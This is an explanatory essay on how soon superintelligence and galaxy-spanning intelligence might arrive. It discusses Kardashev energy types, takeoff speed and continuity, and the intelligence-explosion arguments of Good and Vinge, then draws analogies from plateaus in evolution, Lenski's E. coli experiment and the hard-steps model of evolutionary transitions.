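# How fast superintelligence and a galaxy-scale intelligence could arrive: decades, centuries or longer

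## What is supposed to arrive, and what "fast" and "slow" mean

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, as defined in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A galaxy-scale intelligence, a more distant prospect, would consist of minds that started from one planet and came to occupy a galaxy of a hundred billion stars or more. Some forecasters expect superintelligence within a few years and star-faring industry soon after it. Others expect progress to take centuries, or to stall for long periods between occasional advances. They disagree partly about the facts of research, industry and physics, and partly because they use "fast" and "slow" to mean different things.

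### Superintelligence and the two kinds of galaxy-scale intelligence

Bostrom's definition requires both breadth and a wide margin over humans. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify, nor does a system that only matches a good professional in each field. The definition does not specify how a system achieves that margin. Bostrom noted that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, so a mind much like a human one might qualify through speed alone. At a millionfold speed-up, it could do a year of thinking in about half a minute. A very large number of ordinary minds might also qualify as a group if they coordinated well enough.

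"Galaxy-scale intelligence" can mean either a settled galaxy or an integrated one, and the two lead to different dates. In a settled galaxy, separate minds live around stars throughout the galaxy. In an integrated galaxy, a single mind has parts that span the galaxy, share memories and reach decisions together. Settlement requires only that travellers or machines get everywhere eventually. Integration also requires signals to keep passing back and forth, so a settled galaxy might never become integrated. The speed of light delays these signals, and this delay is called the light lag. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a question sent from one edge would take about 200,000 years to get an answer from the other.

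### The Kardashev scale

The usual scale for civilisations of this size measures power use. In 1964 the Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev asked how strong an extraterrestrial signal must be for ordinary radio telescopes to detect it, and sorted possible senders into three types by energy consumption. A Type I civilisation uses about 4×10¹² watts. Type II uses the energy output of its star, about 4×10²⁶ watts, and Type III uses energy on the scale of its galaxy, about 4×10³⁷ watts.

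Many popular accounts describe Type I as a civilisation that has mastered all the energy of its planet, and add that humanity has not got there yet. Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, went back to the original paper and found the reverse: Kardashev's Type I was a technological level close to that of the Earth in 1964. The planetary reading came from later writers, among them Carl Sagan, who proposed decimal grades with Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts. Later authors turned Sagan's grades into a formula, in which P is power in watts:

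K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Whether humanity already counts as a Type I civilization depends on the definition. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at slightly more than 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), an average of about 1.9×10¹³ watts. That is nearly five times Kardashev's figure for Type I, but it rates 0.73 on Sagan's scale. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7×10¹⁷ watts, roughly nine thousand times what people use.

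The higher types are much further off. The Sun puts out 3.8×10²⁶ watts, about twenty trillion times present human use. Kardashev put the Milky Way's output at roughly 4×10³⁷ watts, though later estimates are lower, from about 9×10³⁶ to 2.6×10³⁷. Human power use would have to double about 44 times to equal the Sun's output, and another 37 times or so to reach Kardashev's figure for the galaxy. World energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025. At that rate it doubles every 41 years, and the first 44 doublings take about 1,800 years. If self-building machinery doubled output every year, they would take 44 years. Whether Type II takes decades or millennia therefore depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

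Kardashev made a similar calculation with growth of 1% a year and got 3,200 years for Type II and 5,800 for Type III. Extrapolation fails for Type III because a civilisation that began at one star could not gather a galaxy's power in 5,800 years, however fast its economy grew. Light from the Sun takes about 26,000 years just to reach the galaxy's centre.

Nielsen also found an ambiguity in the definitions. Kardashev wrote of a civilisation's "own star", but stars differ greatly in brightness, so a civilisation could harness all of a red dwarf's output and still command far less than 4×10²⁶ watts. For timelines that start from Earth, the Sun's output is the natural benchmark. Another limitation is that the scale measures power, not intelligence. A civilisation that had settled a galaxy might use only a small fraction of its starlight, and a Type III civilisation might consist of many separate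 minds.

### The chain of milestones

Between present-day AI and an integrated galaxy lie several distinct events. A forecast for one of them is not a forecast for the next.

| Milestone | What counts as reaching it | What mainly sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | Machines can do essentially all the intellectual work that people do, about as well | Research and computing hardware |
| Superintelligence | An intellect greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest | Whether AI speeds up AI research, and by how much |
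| Automated industry | Machines mine, manufacture and build more such machines without human labour | Robots, materials, energy, construction times |
| Use of a star's output | Kardashev Type II, probably by means of a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around the Sun | Doubling time of industry in space |
| First interstellar launch | A craft leaves that can stop at another star and build there | Propulsion, energy, reliability over long flights |
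| Settled galaxy | Minds live around stars throughout the galaxy | Travel speed, and the pause at each star before the next launch |
| Integrated galaxy | One mind has parts that span the galaxy | Light lag |

This order is the most likely one, but the milestones could arrive in a different order. Automated industry might come before superintelligence if robots improve faster than research ability does. A starship needs a lot of energy, but far less than a star's whole output, so the first launch could come long before the Dyson swarm. Some milestones might also never arrive. A civilisation with a superintelligence might see no reason to leave its own star system, and the last milestone may not be possible.

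### Start date, duration and smoothness

For each link in the chain, we can ask when the process starts, how long it takes, and whether it runs smoothly or in jumps. The debate about AI has separate terms for these questions. A timeline gives the date of a stated milestone. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and its speed is its duration. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, separates both from continuity, which it describes as a measure of surprise: progress is continuous if people could have predicted it from the earlier trend, however steep. A jump, or discontinuity, is progress far above what the earlier trend predicted. A plateau is a long period in which the measured quantity barely changes. The chapter notes that many people use "fast takeoff" and "discontinuous takeoff" interchangeably, although a fast takeoff can be continuous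 and a slow one discontinuous.

Progress can be both fast and smooth, as the first of two invented cases shows. Suppose some agreed measure of AI ability doubles in six months, and each doubling after that takes 10% less time than the one before. Twenty doublings, a millionfold gain, then take about four years and five months. If doubling times had already been visibly shortening in the years before, nobody who had fitted the trend would be surprised at any point.

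Now suppose the same millionfold gain comes in four jumps. Each jump multiplies ability by 32 within a few months, and a plateau of a hundred years separates each jump from the next. Every jump astonishes the people who live through it, but the whole course takes three centuries. If the plateaus lasted six months instead, the same four jumps would be over in two or three years, sooner than the smooth course. A course with jumps and plateaus can therefore be fast or slow, depending on how long the plateaus last.

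Whether progress looks smooth also depends on what one measures. AI ability might improve steadily for years with little economic effect, and the effect might then jump once the systems can finish a job without a person checking it. The researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic output, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. This can be checked, but it would miss a large change inside a laboratory that had not yet reached the economy.

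The terms "slow" and "fast" can also mislead readers who think in centuries. In CeSIA's usage, a slow takeoff lasts months or years and a fast one perhaps days or hours. Christiano has compared a slow takeoff to an Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. A takeoff of two hundred years is outside this range, so two people can both say they expect a slow takeoff and differ by a factor of a hundred on how long it will last. CeSIA also links slow takeoff to linear or exponential growth and fast takeoff to growth whose rate itself rises. That is a reasonable tendency, but the shape of a growth curve does not determine how long the takeoff lasts. Exponential growth with a doubling time of one week, for example, is faster than most accelerating curves anyone has proposed.

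### Where the fast view comes from

The idea that machines would soon overtake their makers is about as old as the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined how this might happen. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend more to raise it to that of a baby, and then a little more to raise it to that of the baby Newton. They would educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, which would lead to an "explosive development in science".

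The most widely cited version is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good concluded that the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating growth in AI ability because AI improves AI. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

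The weak point in Good's argument is between the last two steps. If a machine can design a better successor, improvement continues, but an explosion also requires that further improvements don't become too hard too quickly. In the smooth course above, each doubling took 10% less time than the last, so the total could never exceed five years. If each had taken 10% longer instead, the first twenty would have needed almost 29 years and the first fifty nearly six centuries. Good's premises are consistent with both cases. He also guessed that if people could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the price. That guess concerns the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, not the pace of improvement afterward.

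Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his judgement of the start date but not against the explosion itself, for which he gave no duration. Muehlhauser (2012), in a survey of the arguments, separates the claim that human-level AI has a substantial chance of arriving before 2100 from the claim that vastly superhuman AI would then probably follow through an intelligence explosion.

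The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name and predicted both a start date and a short duration. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end "shortly after". He added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the 2030 limit has not yet passed. "Singularity" is now used more loosely than Vinge used it. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that the world was now in the singularity, which he described as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. He was claiming that the process has started and is smooth, but he didn't say how long it will take.

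Neither Good's argument nor Vinge's prediction covers anything beyond the second milestone. The fast view also requires an industrial explosion to get from superintelligence to the stars within a lifetime. In an industrial explosion, growth in physical production accelerates because machines build the machines used in production.

### The slow view as three claims

The opposing view is looser, and no single author has set it out in full. Its central idea is the bottleneck, an input or step that limits the speed of a whole process however much the other inputs grow. The first claim is that better AI speeds up only part of the research needed to make still better AI, so experiments, hardware and increasingly hard problems will hold progress to stages, some with long plateaus between them. The second is that mines, factories and power plants take years to build however clever their designers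 are, so abundant intelligence will not quickly lead to abundant production, let alone starships. The third is that, because of distance and the speed of light, settling a galaxy would take many thousands of years and joining it into a single mind would take even longer, whatever happens on Earth.

These claims can be true or false independently. A person who expects superintelligence by 2030 can consistently doubt that a starship will leave this century. If the research claim is right, a plateau before superintelligence probably delays everything after it. The industrial claim mostly doesn't affect the first two dates, except where AI research has to wait for new chip factories and power stations. The claim about space would hold even if both the others were false, because a superintelligence that existed tomorrow would still be 26,000 light years from the centre of the galaxy.

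## Plateaus and jumps in the evolution of life

Long plateaus and sudden jumps are easiest to study in biology. Palaeontologists have tracked single species through fossils spanning millions of years, geologists have dated large changes in the organisation of life over about four billion years, and microbiologists have watched bacteria evolve in flasks since 1988. Change stalled in all three cases, but for different reasons, which affect how long a stall lasts and what can end it.

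### Punctuated equilibrium

Charles Darwin expected a complete fossil record to show each species grading finely into its descendants. Palaeontologists found few such sequences, and Darwin and most of his successors blamed gaps in the rocks. In *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972), Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued that many of the abrupt breaks between fossil species are real. They applied a theory biologists already accepted for living animals, in which a new species forms when a small population becomes isolated at the edge of its parent species' range. Such a population can adapt quickly to local conditions, and its range is so small that palaeontologists rarely find its fossils. If the new species later spreads into its parent's territory, it appears abruptly in the rocks there. Eldredge and Gould expected it to change little after that. Punctuated equilibrium is this pattern of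 long stability, or stasis, broken by geologically brief change.

Eldredge's example was a trilobite, *Phacops rana*, that lived in the seas of North America roughly 390 million years ago. The lenses of its eyes were arranged in vertical files, and the number of files stayed the same for long periods, at 18 in the oldest populations, then 17, then 15. In the shallow sea that covered the continent's interior, each form replaced the last without intermediates. Eldredge found only two samples in which the number of files varied within a population. Both came from the edge of the species' range, and each covered a short interval. He concluded that the new forms arose at the edge and then spread inland. A palaeontologist who had only the inland rocks might have inferred that the three forms evolved gradually from one to the next.

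Gould studied a Bermudan land snail, and whether its evolution looked gradual depended on which part of the shell he measured. By his reconstruction, snails that kept a juvenile shell shape into adulthood branched off the main stock four separate times in the last 300,000 years. One measurement of the shell's opening rises steadily through three of these offshoots, as if each had descended from the one before. In another measurement, the variation within two of them runs the opposite way. Eldredge and Gould wrote that neither graph could settle the matter, and they admitted that preconceptions influenced their own reading too.

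A "sudden" change in the fossil record can last longer than recorded history. Supporters of the theory typically say a new species forms over 1% to 10% of its total lifetime, so a species that lasts five million years might take 50,000 to 500,000 years to form. A burst doesn't require any unusual force, either. In *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages*, the palaeobiologist Gene Hunt describes fossil sticklebacks from an ancient lake whose yearly layers of sediment can be counted. The fish lost much of their bony armour. At a resolution of 250 years, Hunt showed that natural selection explains the loss far better than chance, with differences in fitness of 1% to 5% or less. With coarser samples, the same loss would look instantaneous.

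One gradualist reply is that "gradual" can mean either in small steps or at an even speed. Darwin meant small steps, according to *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)*, so a burst of many small steps does not contradict him. Gradualists also dispute the cause that Eldredge and Gould suggested, an internal genetic stability that makes species resist change until speciation disrupts it. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne (2021), in *Punctuated equilibrium is dead; long live the Modern Synthesis*, called the theory "effectively dead" if it includes the mechanisms they proposed, and most biologists have abandoned that part of it. Defenders still support the pattern. Lieberman and Strotz (2025), in *Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023*, attribute most recent challenges to changed definitions of stasis, not to new data.

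Sustained change in one direction is rare in fossil lineages, and stasis is common but not the rule. Hunt fitted statistical models to 251 series of measurements from fossil lineages and found that 5% showed sustained change in one direction, 46% showed stasis, and 49% fitted a random walk, in which each change is independent of the last. *Simple versus complex models of trait evolution and stasis* (Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard, 2015) examined 709 series and allowed for a series to combine different patterns. Stasis alone was the best fit for 38%, but 63% contained stasis for at least part of their length, and sustained trends accounted for 9%. Longer series were less likely to show stasis. It remains unsettled whether most change happens when species split. *Evolution and extinction can occur rapidly* gives one estimate, that about 22% of the differences in DNA letters arise in bursts at speciation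 and the rest accumulate between these events.

Stasis in fossils is also poor evidence that evolution has run out of useful variation. Living populations usually vary a good deal and can change quickly under selection. More likely, a species soon reaches a form that suits its conditions and then changes as those conditions fluctuate. Hunt and colleagues simulated a trait that tracked past temperatures and got a mixture of stasis, random walks and trends much like the one seen in fossils. A fossil plateau may therefore mean that the best available form hardly changed, rather than that evolution failed to find a better one. This is one reason to be careful with the term "punctuated equilibrium" outside biology. The 2017 review *Approaches to Macroevolution* notes that it has become a label for sudden change in any system, even education policy, and recommends restricting it to the physical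 form of species over geological time.

### The major transitions

Much longer plateaus lie between some of the major transitions, which are evolutionary changes in how living things store information or combine into larger units. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). In many of them, units that once reproduced on their own came to reproduce only as parts of a whole. According to *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026), the parts usually specialise and come to depend on one another, and selection then acts mainly on the whole. The dates below are approximate, and some are only bounds.

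| Transition | What changed | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules in compartments | Self-copying molecules came to share one enclosure | Before 3.5 billion years ago, perhaps before 4 billion |
| Chromosomes | Separate genes joined into one strand | In the same early period |
| Genetic code | DNA took over storage, and proteins most of the chemistry | In the same early period |
| Complex cells | Cells acquired a nucleus and energy-producing compartments | Oldest widely accepted fossils about 1.7 billion years old |
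| Sexual reproduction | Offspring began to combine genes from two parents | More than 1 billion years ago |
| Animals, plants and fungi | Cells in one body took on different jobs | Some algae by 1 billion years ago, animals by about 600 million |
| Colonies with sterile castes | Some individuals gave up reproduction and worked for the colony | Termites and ants, roughly 150 million years ago |
| Human language | People could pass on unlimited information by speech | Perhaps 500,000 to 50,000 years ago |

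The transitions are very unevenly spaced. Three fall in the earliest part of life's history, and then perhaps two billion years pass before complex cells appear. During that time bacteria evolved photosynthesis and added oxygen to the air, but cells remained simple. The transitions also differ widely in reach. Miles points out in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* that language involved a single species, while the others affected thousands to billions. Some researchers treat the long gaps as signs of hard steps, which are so improbable that their expected waiting time exceeds the habitable life of a planet. The gaps alone cannot establish that the transitions were that improbable.

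#### Complex cells and the energy limit

The origin of complex cells is the best case for a plateau that ended when a limit was lifted. Bacteria and their relatives, the archaea, have small cells and usually a few thousand genes. Plants, animals and fungi are made of eukaryotic cells, which are typically thousands of times larger by volume and have room for far more DNA. In *The energetics of genome complexity* (2010), Nick Lane and William Martin attributed the difference to where a cell makes its energy.

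A bacterium that respires generates its energy across its outer membrane. If its diameter doubles, its surface grows fourfold and its volume eightfold, so the power available per unit of volume halves. The cell could fold extra membrane inside itself, but Lane and Martin argue that it would need genes close to each stretch of membrane to control respiration. The largest known bacteria do carry thousands of copies of their whole genome, but each copy takes energy to maintain, so a bigger bacterium has little more energy per gene than a smaller one.

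Life escaped this energy limit when an archaeal cell took in a bacterium, whose descendants became mitochondria, the compartments that supply most of the energy in our cells. Over time the mitochondria lost nearly all their genes or passed them to the host, and human mitochondria keep only 37. A cell can thus hold hundreds of mitochondria, each with the few genes it needs on site, without having to maintain hundreds of complete bacterial genomes. Lane and Martin calculated that this allowed a 200,000-fold increase in the number of genes a cell could express. If they are right, bacteria could have kept improving for billions of years without becoming complex cells, because each improvement still had to draw on the same limited energy supply.

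Their explanation is contested. *Membranes, Energetics, and Evolution Across the Prokaryote-Eukaryote Divide* (Lynch and Marinov, 2017) compared cells of many sizes and found no sudden rise in energy supply at the boundary between bacteria and eukaryotes. *The role of mitochondrial energetics in the origin and diversification of eukaryotes* (Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez, 2022) calculated that small early eukaryotes could have managed without mitochondria, although larger ones would have struggled. The energy limit may therefore better explain how complex cells grew large than how they began.

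#### The genetic code and the information limit

A limit on information can hold evolution back in a similar way. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that copying errors restrict the length of a genome. If one letter in a hundred is miscopied, selection can preserve a genome of only about a hundred letters. Accurate copying requires enzymes, but the instructions for those enzymes are longer than that.

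The genetic code raises a related difficulty, because a code is useless without machinery to read it, and in modern cells the code itself specifies that machinery. Prokopenko and colleagues call such a stage an algorithmic bottleneck, because the code, its reader and the feedback that keeps them working together must all arise at once. Their game-theoretic model may explain why few evolutionary paths would get through, but it is still a conjecture that success is rare. Once life had a working code, it could store instructions for an immense variety of proteins.

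### Lenski's bacteria

Nobody can rerun the origin of complex cells, but bacteria evolve fast enough to study in experiments. In February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from nearly identical cells. Every day, his team moves 1% of each population into a fresh flask with a little glucose. These cells multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes about 6.6 generations. The team freezes a sample every 500 generations and can later revive it to compete against its descendants. The populations have passed 75,000 generations.

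The main measure is fitness, here the growth rate of the evolved bacteria relative to the ancestor when both share a flask. Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, compared two curves over 50,000 generations. One levels off at a maximum. The other is a power law, which keeps rising at a falling rate:

w = (1 + bt)ᵃ

Here w is fitness, t is the number of generations, and the fitted values are about 0.095 for a and 0.005 for b. The power law fitted better. When the team fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted the later measurements well, while the levelling curve's predictions were too low. Under the power law, fitness reaches about 1.26 after 2,000 generations, 1.45 after 10,000 and 1.69 after 50,000. It would reach 2.0 only after nearly 300,000 generations, about 120 years into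 the experiment. Progress slows because a helpful mutation tends to add less to a cell that is already well adapted, and because helpful mutations compete with one another.

Viewed more closely, the smooth curve is a series of steps. *Punctuated Evolution Caused by Selection of Rare Beneficial Mutations* (Santiago Elena, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski, 1996) tracked cell size in one population for 3,000 generations. Cell size stayed level for hundreds of generations at a time and rose quickly whenever a helpful mutation spread through the population. Conditions in the flasks stayed the same, so the plateaus did not depend on any outside event.

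#### The citrate jump

A larger jump came much later. The growth medium has always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski, 2008) reported that one of the twelve populations could do so by about generation 31,500. The first citrate users grew poorly on citrate, but by about generation 33,000 they had improved and the population had grown several times larger.

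The delay may have occurred because the change needed one extraordinarily rare mutation, equally likely at any time, or because earlier mutations first had to make it possible. To test this, Blount and his colleagues restarted evolution many times with frozen cells from different points in the population's history. If a single rare mutation were enough, citrate use should have reappeared as readily from early cells as from late ones. It reappeared in a small number of cultures, all started with cells from generation 20,000 or later. Trials with trillions of ancestral cells produced no citrate-using cells. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) traced the visible jump to a duplication that placed a gene for importing citrate next to a genetic switch that is active in oxygen.

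How long a population takes to evolve a new ability depends on how strongly its environment favours the early, weak versions. In Lenski's flasks, fresh glucose arrived every day, so a weak ability to use citrate gave little advantage, and the wait for citrate use lasted 31,500 generations. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli*, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich (2016) kept the same species in conditions where only citrate users could continue to grow, and obtained 46 independent citrate-using strains within 12 to 100 generations.

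### Why search by mutation stalls and then jumps

In the late 1990s Erik van Nimwegen and James Crutchfield developed a mathematical account of such stalls, which they called epochal evolution. In one of their models, each organism is a string of ones and zeros divided into blocks, and its fitness depends only on how many blocks are all ones. So an eight-digit block with seven ones adds no more fitness than a block with none, and a random block has a 1 in 256 chance of being all ones.

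During an epoch, average fitness barely changes, but mutations keep altering the incomplete blocks. These changes don't affect fitness, so the population drifts among equally fit variants until a string happens to complete a block. Its descendants soon take over, and a new epoch begins. Each additional digit in a block makes the next improvement harder to find. In *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* (2000), van Nimwegen and Crutchfield showed that populations usually escape much faster along such neutral paths than through less fit intermediates.

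Plateaus of this kind also appear in more realistic simulations. *Innovation in viruses* reports 1,800 simulated runs of virus evolution, of which 1,043 were best described as bursts separated by long periods of stasis. Another 504 stayed flat, all in constant conditions, and 253 followed a smooth power law. Some bursts followed a change in the environment, and others began with a change inside the population.

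#### An improvement that needs two mutations

This example shows how long a stall can last when an improvement needs two mutations, A and B. The population has 10 million cells (N), and each mutation occurs in one new cell in a billion (u). A cell with both mutations grows 10% faster than the rest, but a lone carrier may still die out by chance. Its probability of founding a lasting line (p) is about one in five.

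If A alone gave the whole benefit, it would appear about once every 100 generations and succeed one time in five, for an average wait of 500 generations. Now suppose that both mutations are necessary and that neither has any effect alone. One or the other appears every 50 generations, but most of the lines that carry it die out by chance. A few drift to tens of thousands of cells, which gives them a real prospect of picking up the missing mutation. The chance that a new line succeeds is about √(2up), or 1 in 50,000. The expected wait in generations is therefore

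T ≈ 1 / (2Nu × √(2up)) = 50 × 50,000 = 2.5 million

If either mutation alone slows growth by 1%, the cell lines carrying it die out sooner. Each line produces about a hundred cells in total before it disappears, so the chance of success drops to 1 in 50 million.

| Case | Average wait in generations | At 6.6 generations a day |
|---|---|---|
| One mutation is enough | 500 | 11 weeks |
| Both needed, each harmless alone | 2.5 million | About 1,000 years |
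| Both needed, each slightly harmful alone | 2.5 billion | About 1 million years |

The rows differ only in the path to the final improvement. The improvement is the same size in each, and takes the same time to spread once a successful line exists. A population ten times larger would cut all three waits to a tenth. A tenfold higher mutation rate would also cut the single mutation's wait to a tenth, but it would cut the harmless pair's wait about 32-fold and the harmful pair's a hundredfold. The calculation assumes that cells do not exchange genes. Where they do, A and B can arise in separate cells and come together later.

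### Three mechanisms of a plateau

Bacteria that wait for a rare variant, cells that run into a resource limit and populations with diminishing returns can all go a long time with little visible progress, but what happens next differs. With diminishing returns, the slow period has no sharp end. Lenski's populations improve more and more slowly, and a curve fitted to their past improvement predicts their later improvement fairly well. A rare variant comes without warning, and the wait for it varies widely. If the average wait is 1,000 years, there is a 10% chance that it ends within about 105 years and a 5% chance that it exceeds 3,000.

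An organism overcomes a resource limit when it gains a new supply or a better way to use the old one. Many changes it previously lacked the resources for may then become possible together. On Lane and Martin's account, this is why mitochondria led to far more than a single improvement.

Real cases often combine these mechanisms. Citrate use required a rare series of mutations and then opened a new food supply. All known complex cells descend from one common ancestor that had mitochondria, so the merger that eased the energy limit may also have been a rare event. Even the seemingly smooth slowdown in Lenski's flasks consists of small jumps when measured closely enough.

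A flat curve alone doesn't show whether a plateau is due to the rarity of a needed variant or to a resource limit, but an experiment sometimes can. Doubling the number of cells halves the expected wait for a rare mutation, but it doesn't help a bacterium that can't supply the energy a larger genome needs.

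## Improbable steps and what their timing can show

We can't rerun the history of life with twice as many cells in an ancient ocean to find out why complex cells took so long to appear, so the main evidence about the major transitions is their dates. Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to infer from these dates how improbable the transitions were. Their results matter to the slow view because people might infer, perhaps wrongly, that if the great steps in the history of life took about a billion years each, the next one will also be slow.

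### Carter's coincidence

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that two apparently unrelated lengths of time are similar. Intelligent life appeared on Earth after four to five billion years, and a star like the Sun shines steadily for about ten billion. Evolution determines the first figure and nuclear physics the second, so they could easily have differed by a factor of a thousand or a million.

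Carter compared a star's lifetime with the time evolution would typically need to produce intelligent observers. If evolution typically needed far less time, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it needed about the same time, the match would be an unexplained coincidence. Carter preferred a third possibility, that evolution typically needs far longer than any star lasts. Most planets would then never produce observers, and the few that did would have to do so before their star failed, probably late in the time available, as happened on Earth.

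He attributed the long typical time to one or two hard steps, and suggested that these might be the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development.

### Why the gaps come out alike

In a draft of *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) raised an objection. If a step should take trillions of years, why did it happen on Earth only a few hundred million years after the step that made it possible? The answer is that we could only find ourselves on a planet where every step succeeded.

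Suppose a step would take 1,000 billion years on average, and planets stay habitable for 5 billion. The step then happens on about one planet in 200. Its chance of happening is the same in every million years, and so few planets succeed early that almost as many succeed in the last million years as in the first. On the planets where the step happens, its date is therefore almost equally likely to fall anywhere in the 5 billion years. A step ten times as hard happens on about a tenth as many planets, but its dates are spread just as evenly.

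The same reasoning works for n hard steps that must happen in order. Let λ₁ to λₙ be their chances per year, t₁ to tₙ the gaps between them, and T the length of the window. The probability density of a particular history is

λ₁e^(−λ₁t₁) × … × λₙe^(−λₙtₙ) ≈ λ₁ × … × λₙ

The approximation holds because each λt is close to zero. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the gaps, so all histories that fit into the window are about equally likely. The difficulty of the steps affects only the share of planets that succeed, which is roughly λ₁ × … × λₙ × Tⁿ/n!.

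On a successful planet, the dates of the steps therefore behave like n points dropped at random on a line of length T. Join the ends of the line to make a circle, and count the join as one more point. The circle now has n + 1 randomly placed points that divide it into n + 1 arcs. No arc differs from the others in any systematic way, so the average length of each is

T / (n + 1)

One of these arcs is the time left over between the last step and the end of the window.

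In the finished essay, *The Great Filter* (1998), Hanson illustrated the result with a person who has an hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks have one, two, three, four and five ten-digit dials, and their expected opening times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Only about one attempt in ten thousand opens all five within the hour. In those attempts, the two easiest locks take roughly their usual times. The two hardest take an average of 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times harder than the other. An average of 0.24 hours remains at the end.

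#### Four or five steps

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable for complex life in about another billion years, so T is about 5.5 billion years. If the remaining billion years is a typical arc, then 5.5/(n + 1) = 1 and n is 4.5, which suggests four or five hard steps. Carter's original figures, ten billion years with five billion left, give n = 1. Later climate models gave the Earth a shorter habitable future, which raised the estimate. Watson's (2008) best guess was four, and Carter later suggested five or six.

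These estimates are rough because they depend on a single leftover interval. Even one hard step would have an 18% chance of finishing with a billion years or less to spare, and twelve hard steps would have a 9% chance of finishing with at least a billion years to spare.

The spacing of past transitions offers a second check. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, surveyed earlier proposals and found five favourite candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, close to the 0.92 billion that the formula gives for five steps. But researchers have also used even spacing as one test for picking candidates, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

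The formula also gives only an average. In Hanson's calculation, the gaps on any one planet have a standard deviation of at least three-quarters of the mean. Life seems to have appeared within about 0.4 billion years of the Earth becoming habitable, and with five hard steps the first gap would be that short about 31% of the time. Hanson (1998) therefore argued, in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, that life's early start on Earth does not show that life starts easily. Shortening gaps also need not mean that the later steps were easier. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, modelled hard steps with disasters that can undo them, and found that the steps bunch towards the present if disasters harm complex life more than simple life.

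### How improbable were the steps?

Carter assumed that the steps are hard and estimated how many there were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) instead chose the steps in advance and used their dates to estimate the expected time for each. In their main calculations, they used a habitable window of 5.2 billion years that opened 4.2 billion years ago. They dated life to 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells to 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction to 1.2 billion, and intelligence to about the present.

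A Bayesian calculation also needs a prior, meaning what one believes before seeing the data. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed almost no prior knowledge. They let the expected wait for each step range from a few minutes, about the time a fast bacterium takes to divide, to 10¹⁹ years. Every factor of ten in that range got the same probability. They then corrected for the fact that we could only observe a planet where all the steps had succeeded.

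In the version with three steps (life, complex cells and intelligence), the prior put 27% of the probability on waits short enough to give intelligence at least a 1% chance of evolving within the window. Updating on the dates cut that share to 0.2% and put about 94% on waits so long that the chance was below one in a trillion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded that intelligent life is exceptionally rare if it needs similar transitions elsewhere.

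The dates support one part of this result better than the other. They are evidence against very short waits, since a step that usually takes a million years is unlikely to have taken a billion. But waits of a trillion and a quadrillion years would produce the same dates on successful planets, so the dates cannot show which is right. The probability given to such long waits therefore depends on the upper limit of the prior. If no step could have an expected wait above about 6 billion years, half the probability in the three-step version would fall on waits that give intelligence better than a 10% chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider so low a limit unreasonable, but they base this on biochemistry rather than the dates, arguing that a transition that needs many parts in place at once could take almost any length of time.

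Better dates would change the result less than one might expect. Even if we found fossils of complex cells from 3 billion years ago, waits of more than a trillion years would still be possible. Evidence that a transition happened twice independently would rule out the extreme waits for that step. The "self-indication assumption", a disputed rule that we should favour theories implying more observers, would also rule them out, because it favours universes where intelligence evolves easily.

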